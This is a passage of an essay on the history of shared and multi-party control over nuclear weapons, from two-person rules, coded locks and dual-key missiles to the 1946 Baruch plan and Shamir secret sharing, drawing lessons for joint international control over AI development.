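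This arrangement is dangerous if nobody else is watching, so the Air Force required at least two centres to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one centre could, its crew had to give up its launch codes and keep only the inhibit code, except at certain raised alert levels. Launch codes could return in an emergency only after a second crew joined the first, and both crews had to authenticate any order.

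Wiese reports that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, so a single crew can only briefly delay a launch that the president has ordered, not veto it. The power to inhibit still lets a crew delay a rogue colleague for long enough to bring in help.

### The submarine procedure

The Navy relies on more people in one place to launch a submarine's missiles, because a submarine at sea cannot count on a second crew elsewhere to vote on the launch. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that fires the missiles. According to Knight-Boyle, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles are ready about fifteen minutes after the order arrives.

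Requiring four people on a submarine is not necessarily safer than requiring two, because the captain commands the other three and all four live in the same vessel and hear the same news. Two Minuteman crews in separate bunkers are closer to independent, since neither commands the other.

Submarine crews also kept the physical ability to launch without outside help for much longer. The Navy did not finish fitting its missiles with a device that requires an outside code until 1997. Before then, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could still have launched if enough members agreed. Communicating with submarines is difficult, and the Navy did not want a broken radio link to disarm them.

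### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because a measure that serves one goal tends to harm the other. An extra lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but the lock can jam or its code may not arrive. Halting AI development involves the same trade-off between wrongful and missed halts.

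The Minuteman rules partly escape the dilemma by combining a strict threshold inside each crew with a loose one among the crews. Suppose that each officer would refuse a genuine order with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Each crew then has a 64% chance (0.8²) of voting to launch, and the chance that at least two of the five crews vote is 94%. If all five crews had to vote, the chance of a launch would be only 11%. Now suppose that one officer in a thousand would turn a key without an order. The chance that both members of a given crew would do so is one in a million, and the chance that two or more crews would is about one in a hundred billion, even if they had all the codes they needed.

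These figures apply only if the officers act independently. But a convincing forged order would fool many officers at once, and conspirators would have talked to each other.

The Air Force also makes refusals rarer than in the example. Wiese explains that its screening programme removes people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This makes sense if deterrence depends on obedience, but it means the second officer is there to catch a fake order or an unstable colleague, not to judge whether a genuine order is a good one.

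### Locks for weapons in Europe

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until a higher authority releases the code. The simplest were mechanical combination locks. Later versions are electronic and built deep inside the weapon, and some disable it after too many wrong attempts.

The two-person rule protects a weapon only while the people guarding it are loyal and in control of the site. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and American control of some of them was weak. Congressional inspectors and the weapons scientist Harold Agnew found foreign aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. In one case, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission,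 the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, were a better solution. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has pieced together their history, says they were originally introduced because of the allies, but that they also guard against terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops.

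On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

- to stop a single disturbed individual
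- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

Wiesner thought the existing equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but the last aim needed further research. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

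The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". Military leaders came to accept the locks partly because they could then spread the weapons over more sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them. Installation was slow, however. When Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, fought over Cyprus in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no PALs.

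### The disputed zeros

A lock gives no protection against people who already know the code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had for years kept the Minuteman unlock code set to eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had insisted on the locks, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him, by Blair's account in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

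In a document for the House Armed Services Committee, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the crews' technical manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code dials on the unlocking panel stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Blair adds that they stayed there during a launch, and that the launch checklist included a step for turning a switch but none for entering a code. A step for entering a code first appeared in the March 1978 checklist, after Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels.

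Blair's main point, that the lock did not restrain the crews before 1977, looks right. The missing step in the checklist is stronger evidence than the position of the dials, which could have rested at zero between uses. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which describes a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the centre. If the code was there to remove, the crews already had what they needed to unlock the missiles. The Air Force's denial may still be literally true, since it has never fired a Minuteman in war.

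The reason for the change was mostly money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch officers, a reduction that Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* puts at a third. This meant letting one member of each crew sleep during a shift, though according to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along. With one officer asleep, the two-person rule provided little check on the other, so the Air Force finally needed a lock that worked.

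### The president's single key

Officers check at every step of a launch that the order is genuine, but nobody has to agree that it is wise. The US president may consult advisers but does not need their consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not part of the chain of command.

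This "sole authority" goes back to Harry Truman, who took control of the atomic bomb in August 1945 after playing little part in planning its use. The National Security Council wrote this authority into policy in 1948.

In the 1950s, the practical alternative to sole presidential authority was often worse. President Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack could cut him off from his forces, so he gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. This was closer to a 1-of-n rule than to shared control, because any of several commanders could start a nuclear war alone in some circumstances. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in 1961 that a subordinate facing a major Russian military action could start one. For part of the 1960s, standing orders also called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China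 if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson had those orders revised in 1968, and the last formal advance permission appears to have ended in 1992. Later presidents removed some dangers by moving control upwards, but this also left everyone dependent on one person's judgement.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown in Vietnam and was training as a Minuteman officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It said a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. The Air Force eventually discharged him.

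The Air Force's reaction was understandable, because an enemy might doubt that the missiles would fly if every launch officer felt entitled to assess the president's sanity. But Hering had found a gap in the system. As the journalist Ron Rosenbaum has pointed out, the procedure carefully checks the identity of the person who issues the order but does not check that person's state of mind.

Former officials think that a president who suddenly ordered a nuclear strike for no reason would not succeed. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that this was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Officers must refuse an illegal order, and military lawyers review the prepared war plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to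 a refusal.

These restraints rely on habit and persuasion, and their strength depends on who is present. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott appealed to officials to resist an unwise order (*Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, 2026), but none of those officials has a key of their own.

### Proposals for a second consent

Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. In the first, missiles may be on their way and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Almost nobody proposes adding a keyholder in these cases. In the second, the president wants to strike first and usually has more time, and reformers have concentrated on these cases.

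*The President and the Bomb* (2018), by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, proposes requiring two officials to certify an order for a nuclear first strike before it is carried out. The secretary of defence would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Either could therefore prevent a launch, but only on those grounds.

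Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, reintroduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2025. It would go further, forbidding a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Another House bill would only require the secretary of defence to notify Congress before carrying out a launch order given without a declaration of war, and would not let Congress block the launch.

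These proposals raise the threshold for launching where a wrongful launch is much worse than a missed one, and leave it low where retaliation may be urgent (see the earlier error table).

First strikes and retaliation are hard to tell apart. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War. A president who launched in response to one would have been striking first while everyone involved believed it was retaliation, so a rule that covered only first strikes would not have helped. Some analysts therefore want the United States to give up launching on warning, so that there would always be time to check whether a warning was real.

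Another objection concerns deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly to reassure allies who face larger conventional armies. A public vote in Congress would also warn an enemy of an attack. Betts and Waxman's scheme has less of this problem, because two officials can act in secret within minutes.

Those two officials, however, owe their jobs to the president. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, but the next official in line carried out the order that same evening. A president determined to launch could likewise try replacing officials until one agreed. This would take time and cause alarm, which offers some protection, but less than an independent keyholder would. Congress is independent, but that also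 makes it slower and less predictable.

There is also a constitutional argument that Congress cannot limit the commander-in-chief in this way, but it is not conclusive. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) points out that the president's nuclear powers rest partly on statutes that Congress can amend, including one that lets the president transfer weapons to the military.

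None of these proposals has become law, although 61% of Americans in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. Blair, who also spent years on the problem, told Jacobson (2018) in *Q&A* that he had briefed about thirty members of Congress on it.

### Russia's three briefcases

Some writers cite Russia as an example of shared control at the top. Its president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase linked to the nuclear command system. According to some accounts, at least one of the other two must confirm the president's order, while according to others, their briefcases are for consultation or serve as backups if the president is dead or out of reach. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the decision to the president alone, but outsiders cannot reliably find out what the equipment requires.

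If two of the three officials must agree, the president cannot launch alone, but if any one briefcase is enough, each of the three can. A photograph of the officials with their briefcases would not show which rule applies.

Even a genuine 2-of-3 rule would have been a weak safeguard in August 1991, when a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power. They cut President Gorbachev off from his nuclear briefcase at his holiday home, and the defence minister, who had another, was one of the plotters.

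### Where a PAL puts control

Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, show that a lock can keep a dangerous machine under control even when someone else has it. Advocates of locks on AI chips sometimes cite PALs as a precedent for control by several parties, but they are poor evidence for that, because a PAL mainly moves control upwards, from whoever has the weapon to whoever has the code.

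With coded locks, allied forces in Europe could no longer use the weapons just because they physically held them. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes. Pakistan later worried that American lock technology might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable Pakistani weapons.

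Mark Nitzberg's proposal for AI chips that need regular messages to keep running has the same structure as a PAL. If a single actor held the codes, the proposal would give that actor the power to halt AI development without restraining how it used that power. A two-person rule in the actor's control room would help against a rogue technician or a forged instruction, but it would not protect a foreign developer from a shutdown that the actor's leaders had properly authorised.

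A coded lock can be built so that opening it takes more than one person. Some early mechanical locks let two people each know half of the combination. But if both people answer to the same commander, splitting the combination only adds another two-person rule. Wiesner noted that the codes could be held at any level of command, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, but his memo did not mention giving half of a code to the host government.

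## Weapons under two governments' keys, and the 1946 dispute over vetoes

By the time Wiesner wrote his memo, Britain already held something close to half of a code under a *dual-key arrangement*, in which nobody can use a weapon unless two governments each consent. The two officers in a Minuteman crew both answer to the president, but these keyholders answered to different leaders, who might disagree about whether to fight. Dual-key weapons are therefore a closer precedent than Minuteman crews for states that share control over AI.

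### Thor missiles in Britain

In February 1958, after eighteen months of negotiation, Britain agreed to host American Thor missiles. It eventually hosted sixty, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for having too little control over American nuclear operations in the country, so ministers asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control", according to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000).

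Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Launch orders came through two separate channels, one from the US Strategic Air Command and one from the Air Ministry in London. At the end of a fifteen-minute countdown, a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government therefore had a real veto over launching.

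The British veto was stronger than the American one. Everyone on a site's launch crew was British except for one American serviceman. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have fired a Thor against British wishes, but they are less sure that the British could not have fired one against American wishes. The missiles never had coded locks. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer's engineers then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find and report weaknesses.

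American custody of the warheads had also weakened as the missiles were made readier to fire. The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the missiles, which would then have needed between 24 and 57 hours to become operational. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the decision was made in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles, which made a fifteen-minute response possible. But American law required the United States to keep custody of its warheads. A memo to the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, pointed out how hard it had become to claim custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain had the other key and could claim exclusive custody by the same reasoning.

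The two keys also controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors made ready to fire within fifteen minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. Cross had the authority to do so, and the local American headquarters would have noticed, but historians have found no sign that leaders in Washington knew. This was a serious step for one keyholder to take alone, because American officials were treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow intended to fire them, and Moscow could have read the Thors in the same way. An AI agreement that required joint consent only for releasing a model would leave a similar gap, because each party could still train a model to the point of release alone.

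The key also gave Britain no say in whether there would be a war. On 26 October Kennedy promised to telephone the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, before doing anything drastic. The most senior official at the Foreign Office, Sir Harold Caccia, advised that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". The United States had about 5,000 other warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, and none of them needed a British key. Britain could keep sixty missiles out of a war, but it could not prevent the war or avoid being a target. Macmillan also offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision if that would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, back down without humiliation, but Kennedy showed no interest.

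The American bombers stationed in Britain had no second key. The two governments had an understanding, repeated in *Procedures for the Committing to the Attack of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (1958), that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". If a president had ignored it, Britain would have had grounds for complaint, but there was no British officer in the cockpit to refuse.

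### Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey

The United States placed thirty Jupiter missiles in Italy and fifteen in Turkey, under NATO's supreme commander, an American general. Each host country owned its missiles, the United States owned the warheads, and launching required a key from both. American officials mostly worried that the hosts had too much control over the Jupiters, whereas the argument in Britain had been about whether the host had enough.

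Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned in early 1959 that Jupiter missiles would give Turkey a "more or less indefinitely continuing power to start general war" by firing them in haste or error. He added that the United States could not easily take them back if an irresponsible government came to power. His memo is among the declassified papers on Turkey published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University. The Turkish army seized power in 1960, when no Jupiters had arrived but American nuclear bombs were already in the country. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, later said that NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered the weapons out. Norstad denied it and said that officers had only done a routine review of their evacuation plans.

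Members of the committee toured fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries at the end of 1960. Their report described American custody of the weapons as "fictional", according to a State Department summary in the National Security Archive. The law required American custody and control in any situation short of hostilities, but the committee believed the military had in practice arranged joint possession with the host country. The committee wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, and separate American vehicles to evacuate warheads in an emergency. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, complained that Italy had too few custodians.

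The State Department official who wrote the summary noted with some irritation that the committee had gone looking for lax custody. But the department's own papers support much of the complaint. *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements* concedes that the agreements with allies "neither expressly define nor imply" how American control would work. A typical clause made the United States responsible for custody and promised that it would assign some personnel. The vagueness was partly deliberate. When the committee asked the Eisenhower administration to submit joint possession to Congress as a change in the law, the administration declined because this would limit American freedom of action.

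Kennedy was worried enough to stop sending weapons to allied forces until there were plans to fit them with coded locks. He wondered whether the existing controls "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He had reason to worry about American troops too. In July 1961 a State Department lawyer, John Pender, read a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff found the custody system satisfactory. In an account reprinted by OpEdNews, Pender said the paper left him with the feeling that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit" without waiting for the president. If Pender was right, troops might have used the weapons without either government's consent.

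Italy, one of the host countries, wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its soil, and by January 1962 it had a separate agreement on consent. A host's key was a weaker check where Americans also ran the launch site. In Turkey, Americans ran the Jupiters while Turkish crews trained, and they handed over the first missile only on 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy announced the discovery of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Until then the Americans had both the warheads and the launch controls, so a Turkish refusal, unlike a British one, would have depended on the Americans honoring it. On the same day Kennedy, who evidently did not think the American key was enough, had the Joint Chiefs tell the custodians in Turkey and Italy to destroy or disable the warheads if anyone tried to fire them without his authority.

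Kennedy then traded away the Jupiters in Turkey by secretly promising Khrushchev that the United States would remove them. American crews dismantled the missiles in Italy and Turkey in April 1963 (for the Air Force's plan, see National Security Archive, 2023). Turkey did not know about the bargain at the time, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his Turkish counterpart that Washington had refused even to discuss the comparison with Cuba. Turkey's veto over firing the missiles did not let it stop the United States from removing them. More generally, someone who holds one of two keys can refuse to use a machine but cannot make the other keyholder keep supplying it.

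### Bomarc warheads in Canada

The Bomarc was an unmanned anti-aircraft missile with a nuclear warhead meant to destroy Soviet bombers on their way across Canada. The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, accepted the missiles but delayed taking the warheads, and insisted on "joint control" if they ever came. Time reported that his rival Lester Pearson pointed out that American law forbade joint control.

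Pearson won the election of April 1963 and signed an agreement that August. The Americans kept custody of the warheads, and both countries had to agree before anyone fired them, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Canada’s H-Bombs*. Pearson stressed that this did not add to the number of governments with nuclear weapons "at their independent disposal". The two Canadian leaders disagreed less than they seemed to, because Canada shared control over firing the weapons without sharing possession of them.

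Custody in Canada was much tighter than in Europe. Each of the two Canadian sites had 28 launchers, usually with the warheads already inside the missiles. *Secrets of the BOMARC* (Maloney, 2014) explains that American custodians held the key to the launcher door and that nobody could be alone inside. Canadians helped to load and unload the warheads but could not enter the building where Americans maintained them. Veterans Maloney interviewed said that none of the Canadians ever saw inside the package.

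Canadians guarded the approaches. Pete Pederson, a former air force policeman at North Bay, recalls in *Canada's Bomarc Missiles* that at least two people had to enter a secure area together. He says the alarm operator gave them a number over the line, and they had to reply with the number that brought the total to a figure set for that shift. If the sum was wrong, the operator assumed someone was forcing them and sent an armed team.

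Canada had much less control over the delivery of the warheads than over the launchers. The American president had to authorize the shipment personally, and Kennedy's assassination delayed it. President Johnson signed the order on 30 December 1963, and the first warheads landed about a day later. Canadian officers soon wrote about the warheads' "recent sudden arrival", and the customs service wanted to inspect them.

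A more serious weakness was that a government has only minutes to decide whether to shoot at an approaching bomber. Pearson expected to have a hotline to Kennedy, but it would help only if both leaders were near a telephone. Each government could instead consent in advance under stated conditions, but then it would no longer make a fresh judgement at the moment of use. Any shared control over AI that had to work at the speed of a cyberattack would face the same problem. Canada could, however, leave the arrangement easily. Pearson said that to end it "we would write another Note", and the last warheads left in April 1972.

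### A fleet with several vetoes

The most ambitious plan would have given several allies a share in a single nuclear force. American officials first proposed it in 1960, partly to satisfy West Germany, which had promised not to build nuclear weapons but did not want a permanently inferior position in the alliance. In December 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan agreed to use their "best endeavours" to develop a multilateral NATO nuclear force (Hansard, 1963).

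By then the plan was for a fleet of 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. The members of this Multilateral Force would own the ships jointly, and every crew would include sailors from at least three countries, so that no government could seize a ship. The US Navy tested the idea in 1964 and 1965 by running a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, with sailors from several NATO navies, who managed well enough. Mixed crews solved the problem of seizure, which had worried Congress about the Jupiters.

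Under the American proposal, the fleet could fire only if its main members, including the United States, agreed unanimously. An enemy might reasonably doubt that they ever would. A majority rule would have made the fleet more usable, but it would have let others fire American warheads over an American objection, and the president could not have agreed to that on his own authority. Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, noted in his July 1962 *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* that handing nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime would take a treaty or the approval of both houses of Congress.

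The plan was therefore a poor bargain for the allies, who would pay for most of the fleet but need American consent to use it. The United States could still use thousands of other weapons without their consent. Some Americans hinted that the United States might give up its veto one day if Western Europe united. That made the plan more attractive to the West German government, but it also alarmed the Soviet government more, because it did not want German officers to have any part in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

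France refused to join because President de Gaulle wanted a force that only France controlled. Britain, which already had its own bombs, was unenthusiastic, and its new Labour government proposed a different scheme in late 1964. Johnson stopped pressing the allies that December, and the project faded. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then forbade nuclear states to transfer control over their weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly.

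The force failed because the American veto made it nearly pointless for the allies, and Congress would not accept giving up that veto. The allies could have lived with vetoes that were only cumbersome.

### What NATO allies can refuse today

NATO chose consultation instead. In 1962 its members agreed to consult before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. Four years later they set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies without nuclear weapons could discuss how the alliance might use them. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the historian Jeffrey Michaels's study of the internal debates, finds that officials wanted to consult the other members adequately without giving them a veto that would make the threat of nuclear retaliation less believable. They kept the procedure deliberately vague, although it would almost certainly have caused trouble in a war.

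The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, about a hundred in total according to a 2023 estimate. Americans guard them and hold the codes, and allied pilots train to drop some of them. According to NATO, a mission needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group works by consensus and includes every ally except France, so in principle each of about thirty governments can veto a NATO nuclear strike.

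This check is much weaker than it appears. According to the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), only the president and the prime minister decide whether to use the weapons. If the group deadlocked, the president could order American forces to carry out the same strike outside NATO's procedures. Even within those procedures, fewer people may have to consent than the organisation chart suggests. Taylor's memorandum described how the president would release weapons to the American commander in Europe, to be used as NATO's supreme commander directed, and the same general held both posts.

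A host government can still refuse to let its own aircraft take off. If Belgium does so, no Belgian aircraft will drop an American bomb, whatever the alliance's procedures are. In this narrow sense the dual key still exists, with the host country's pilot in place of the British launch officer. The American lock also remains, and it is more reliable than it was in 1960.

The two governments can still clash over possession of the weapons. In 1975 Turkey began taking over American bases after Congress cut off military aid. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told President Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably meaning the places where the weapons were kept. The defence secretary planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and to get the weapons out. When the National Security Archive published these papers in 2019, the two countries were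 in dispute over Syria and people were asking about the security of some fifty bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base.

### Spreading the plants

All these arrangements divided control over some of a state's weapons, but the state had many more. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, its officials considered putting the whole technology under international control.

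The first version came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. Their report, published in March 1946, argued that a treaty banning the bomb could not rest on inspection alone. The plants that made fuel for reactors could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of governments that had reason to hide them. It would be simpler to take the dangerous activities away from governments and give them to an international authority, which would own the uranium supplies and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could keep safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Any national enrichment plant would then violate the treaty, whatever its stated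 purpose.

This left the possibility that a government would seize the authority's plants on its own territory. The report proposed spreading the plants among several countries. If five powers each hosted a fifth of the capacity, a state that seized its share would leave the other four with four fifths. They would also know at once that something was wrong, and would have perhaps a year to respond before the violator had a useful number of bombs.

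The scheme needed no vote, so nobody could veto the response to a seizure. Each state relied on the plants on its own soil for protection. These plants might discourage a seizure, but if deterrence failed, the response would be an arms race, with several states building bombs as fast as they could. The scheme also required the United States to help build plants in the Soviet Union, and until those existed the Americans would have all the capacity and all the bombs.

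### Baruch's rule and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties was worthless. On 14 June 1946 he proposed an authority much like the one in the report, but added swift and certain punishment for violations. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

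Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, under which every state would destroy its stock within three months. Governments would punish violators under their own laws, and discussions about international control would come afterwards. He rejected any change to the veto.

The votes explain much of this. Under the Security Council's original rule of seven votes out of eleven, any five members could block a punishment even without vetoes. In 1946 the Soviet Union could count on only itself and Poland, which left it three short. Most of the other members were allies or clients of the United States, so as Moscow saw it, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept punishment, possibly war, on a vote the Americans could expect to win. An international authority with the same majority would also have owned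 Soviet uranium and decided how much atomic industry the country could have. Its inspectors would have travelled through a closed police state and, in the process, seen where its armed forces were.

The American fear was equally well founded. Under Gromyko's treaty, the Americans would have destroyed a stock of roughly ten bombs that everyone knew about, while nobody could have checked what the Soviet Union was building. If inspectors had later found a secret plant, the Soviet Union could have vetoed the punishment.

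Each side also wanted the other to go first. Baruch's plan would have put controls in place before the United States gave up its bombs, so for several years the United States could have stopped the process by deciding that the other side had not done enough. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained about this in a letter to the president that July. Baruch's staff replied that a treaty would fix the stages in advance. That was reasonable in principle, but the Soviet Union could not have enforced the schedule against the only country with atomic bombs.

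Wallace and Acheson thought the quarrel over the veto was unnecessary. If a great power broke the agreement and began to arm, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a Security Council veto would not stop them. Nor would abolishing the veto make them any more willing to fight. Acheson feared that demanding its abolition would only give the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse the agreement. He was probably right that abolishing the veto had little practical value, though Baruch had a point that an explicit veto would have let a violator claim that resistance was illegal.

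In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to the daily work of inspectors, though it would still apply to punishment. On 30 December the commission approved a report along Baruch's lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's proposals when they reached a vote in the Security Council in June 1948.

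A better voting rule might not have saved the talks. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly that had been the subject of the negotiations.

### The veto that Britain gave up

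For a few years Britain had a formal veto over the American arsenal. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The United States asked for that consent before it bombed Japan, and Britain gave it in July 1945. But the agreement was secret, and senior members of Congress were appalled to learn of it in 1947. Britain needed American help and had never had an officer in a position to stop an American bomber, so in January 1948 it gave up the veto in a new agreement on sharing atomic information and uranium.

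The Thor key covered only sixty missiles, but British crews operated them, so Britain could enforce its refusal without relying on anyone's promise. Canada's veto was weaker because it depended on a decision within minutes. Turkey's was weaker still while Americans ran the launch sites. The Quebec veto, the understanding about bases and NATO's present consensus rule apply much more broadly, but they work only as long as the president chooses to respect them.

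In every case the United States kept enough weapons outside the arrangement to fight a nuclear war alone. It shared the power to use particular missiles because it wanted places to base them, and in 1946 it offered to give up its monopoly, but only once controls applied to every other country. An AI agreement modelled on the Thor keys could give each host country a real veto over the data centres on its soil, but it would not restrain a leading state that had enough computing power at home.

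## Secret sharing and multisignatures, and how they have failed

Some early nuclear locks allowed two people to each hold half of the combination. This is a poor way to share a secret, because someone who knows three digits of a six-digit combination has only 1,000 possibilities left to try instead of a million. The lock also becomes useless if either person dies or forgets their half. In 1979 cryptographers solved both problems with *secret sharing*, which splits a secret so that any k shares recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing.

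Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented secret sharing independently, according to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but all the others can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs that many padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number.

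### Three shares out of five

Three points determine a parabola. To share a secret number so that any three of five people can recover it, a dealer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each person a different point on the curve. Any three people can work out the parabola and find the secret, but two cannot, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at every possible height.

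Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 17, the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again, so 28 becomes 11. Suppose the secret is 6 and the dealer picks 5 and 3 at random to make the curve f(x) = 6 + 5x + 3x². The five shares are:

| Holder (x) | f(x) | Share, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | 48 | 14 |
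| 4 | 74 | 6 |
| 5 | 106 | 4 |

Holder 4's share happens to equal the secret, but holder 4 has no way to know that.

Now suppose holders 1, 2 and 5 meet. The secret is f(0), which they can find by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on who is present. To get one holder's weight, take each other holder's number, divide it by the difference between that number and the first holder's, and multiply the results together:

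- Holder 1: 2/(2 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1) = 5/2, which is 11 modulo 17
- Holder 2: 1/(1 − 2) × 5/(5 − 2) = −5/3, which is 4
- Holder 5: 1/(1 − 5) × 2/(2 − 5) = 1/6, which is 3

The fractions become whole numbers. Dividing by 2, for example, is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which counts as 1. The holders then compute 11 × 14 + 4 × 11 + 3 × 4 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17.

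If holder 5 does not take part, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret is 11 + 3s modulo 17, where s is the missing share. If s is 4 the secret is 6, and if s is 2 the secret is 0. Each of the 17 possible values of s gives a different secret, and all are equally likely because the dealer chose the curve at random, so the two holders know no more about the secret than a stranger does. With ordinary whole numbers, the shares would leak information. For example, holder 1 could tell from a share of 14 that the secret was at most 14.

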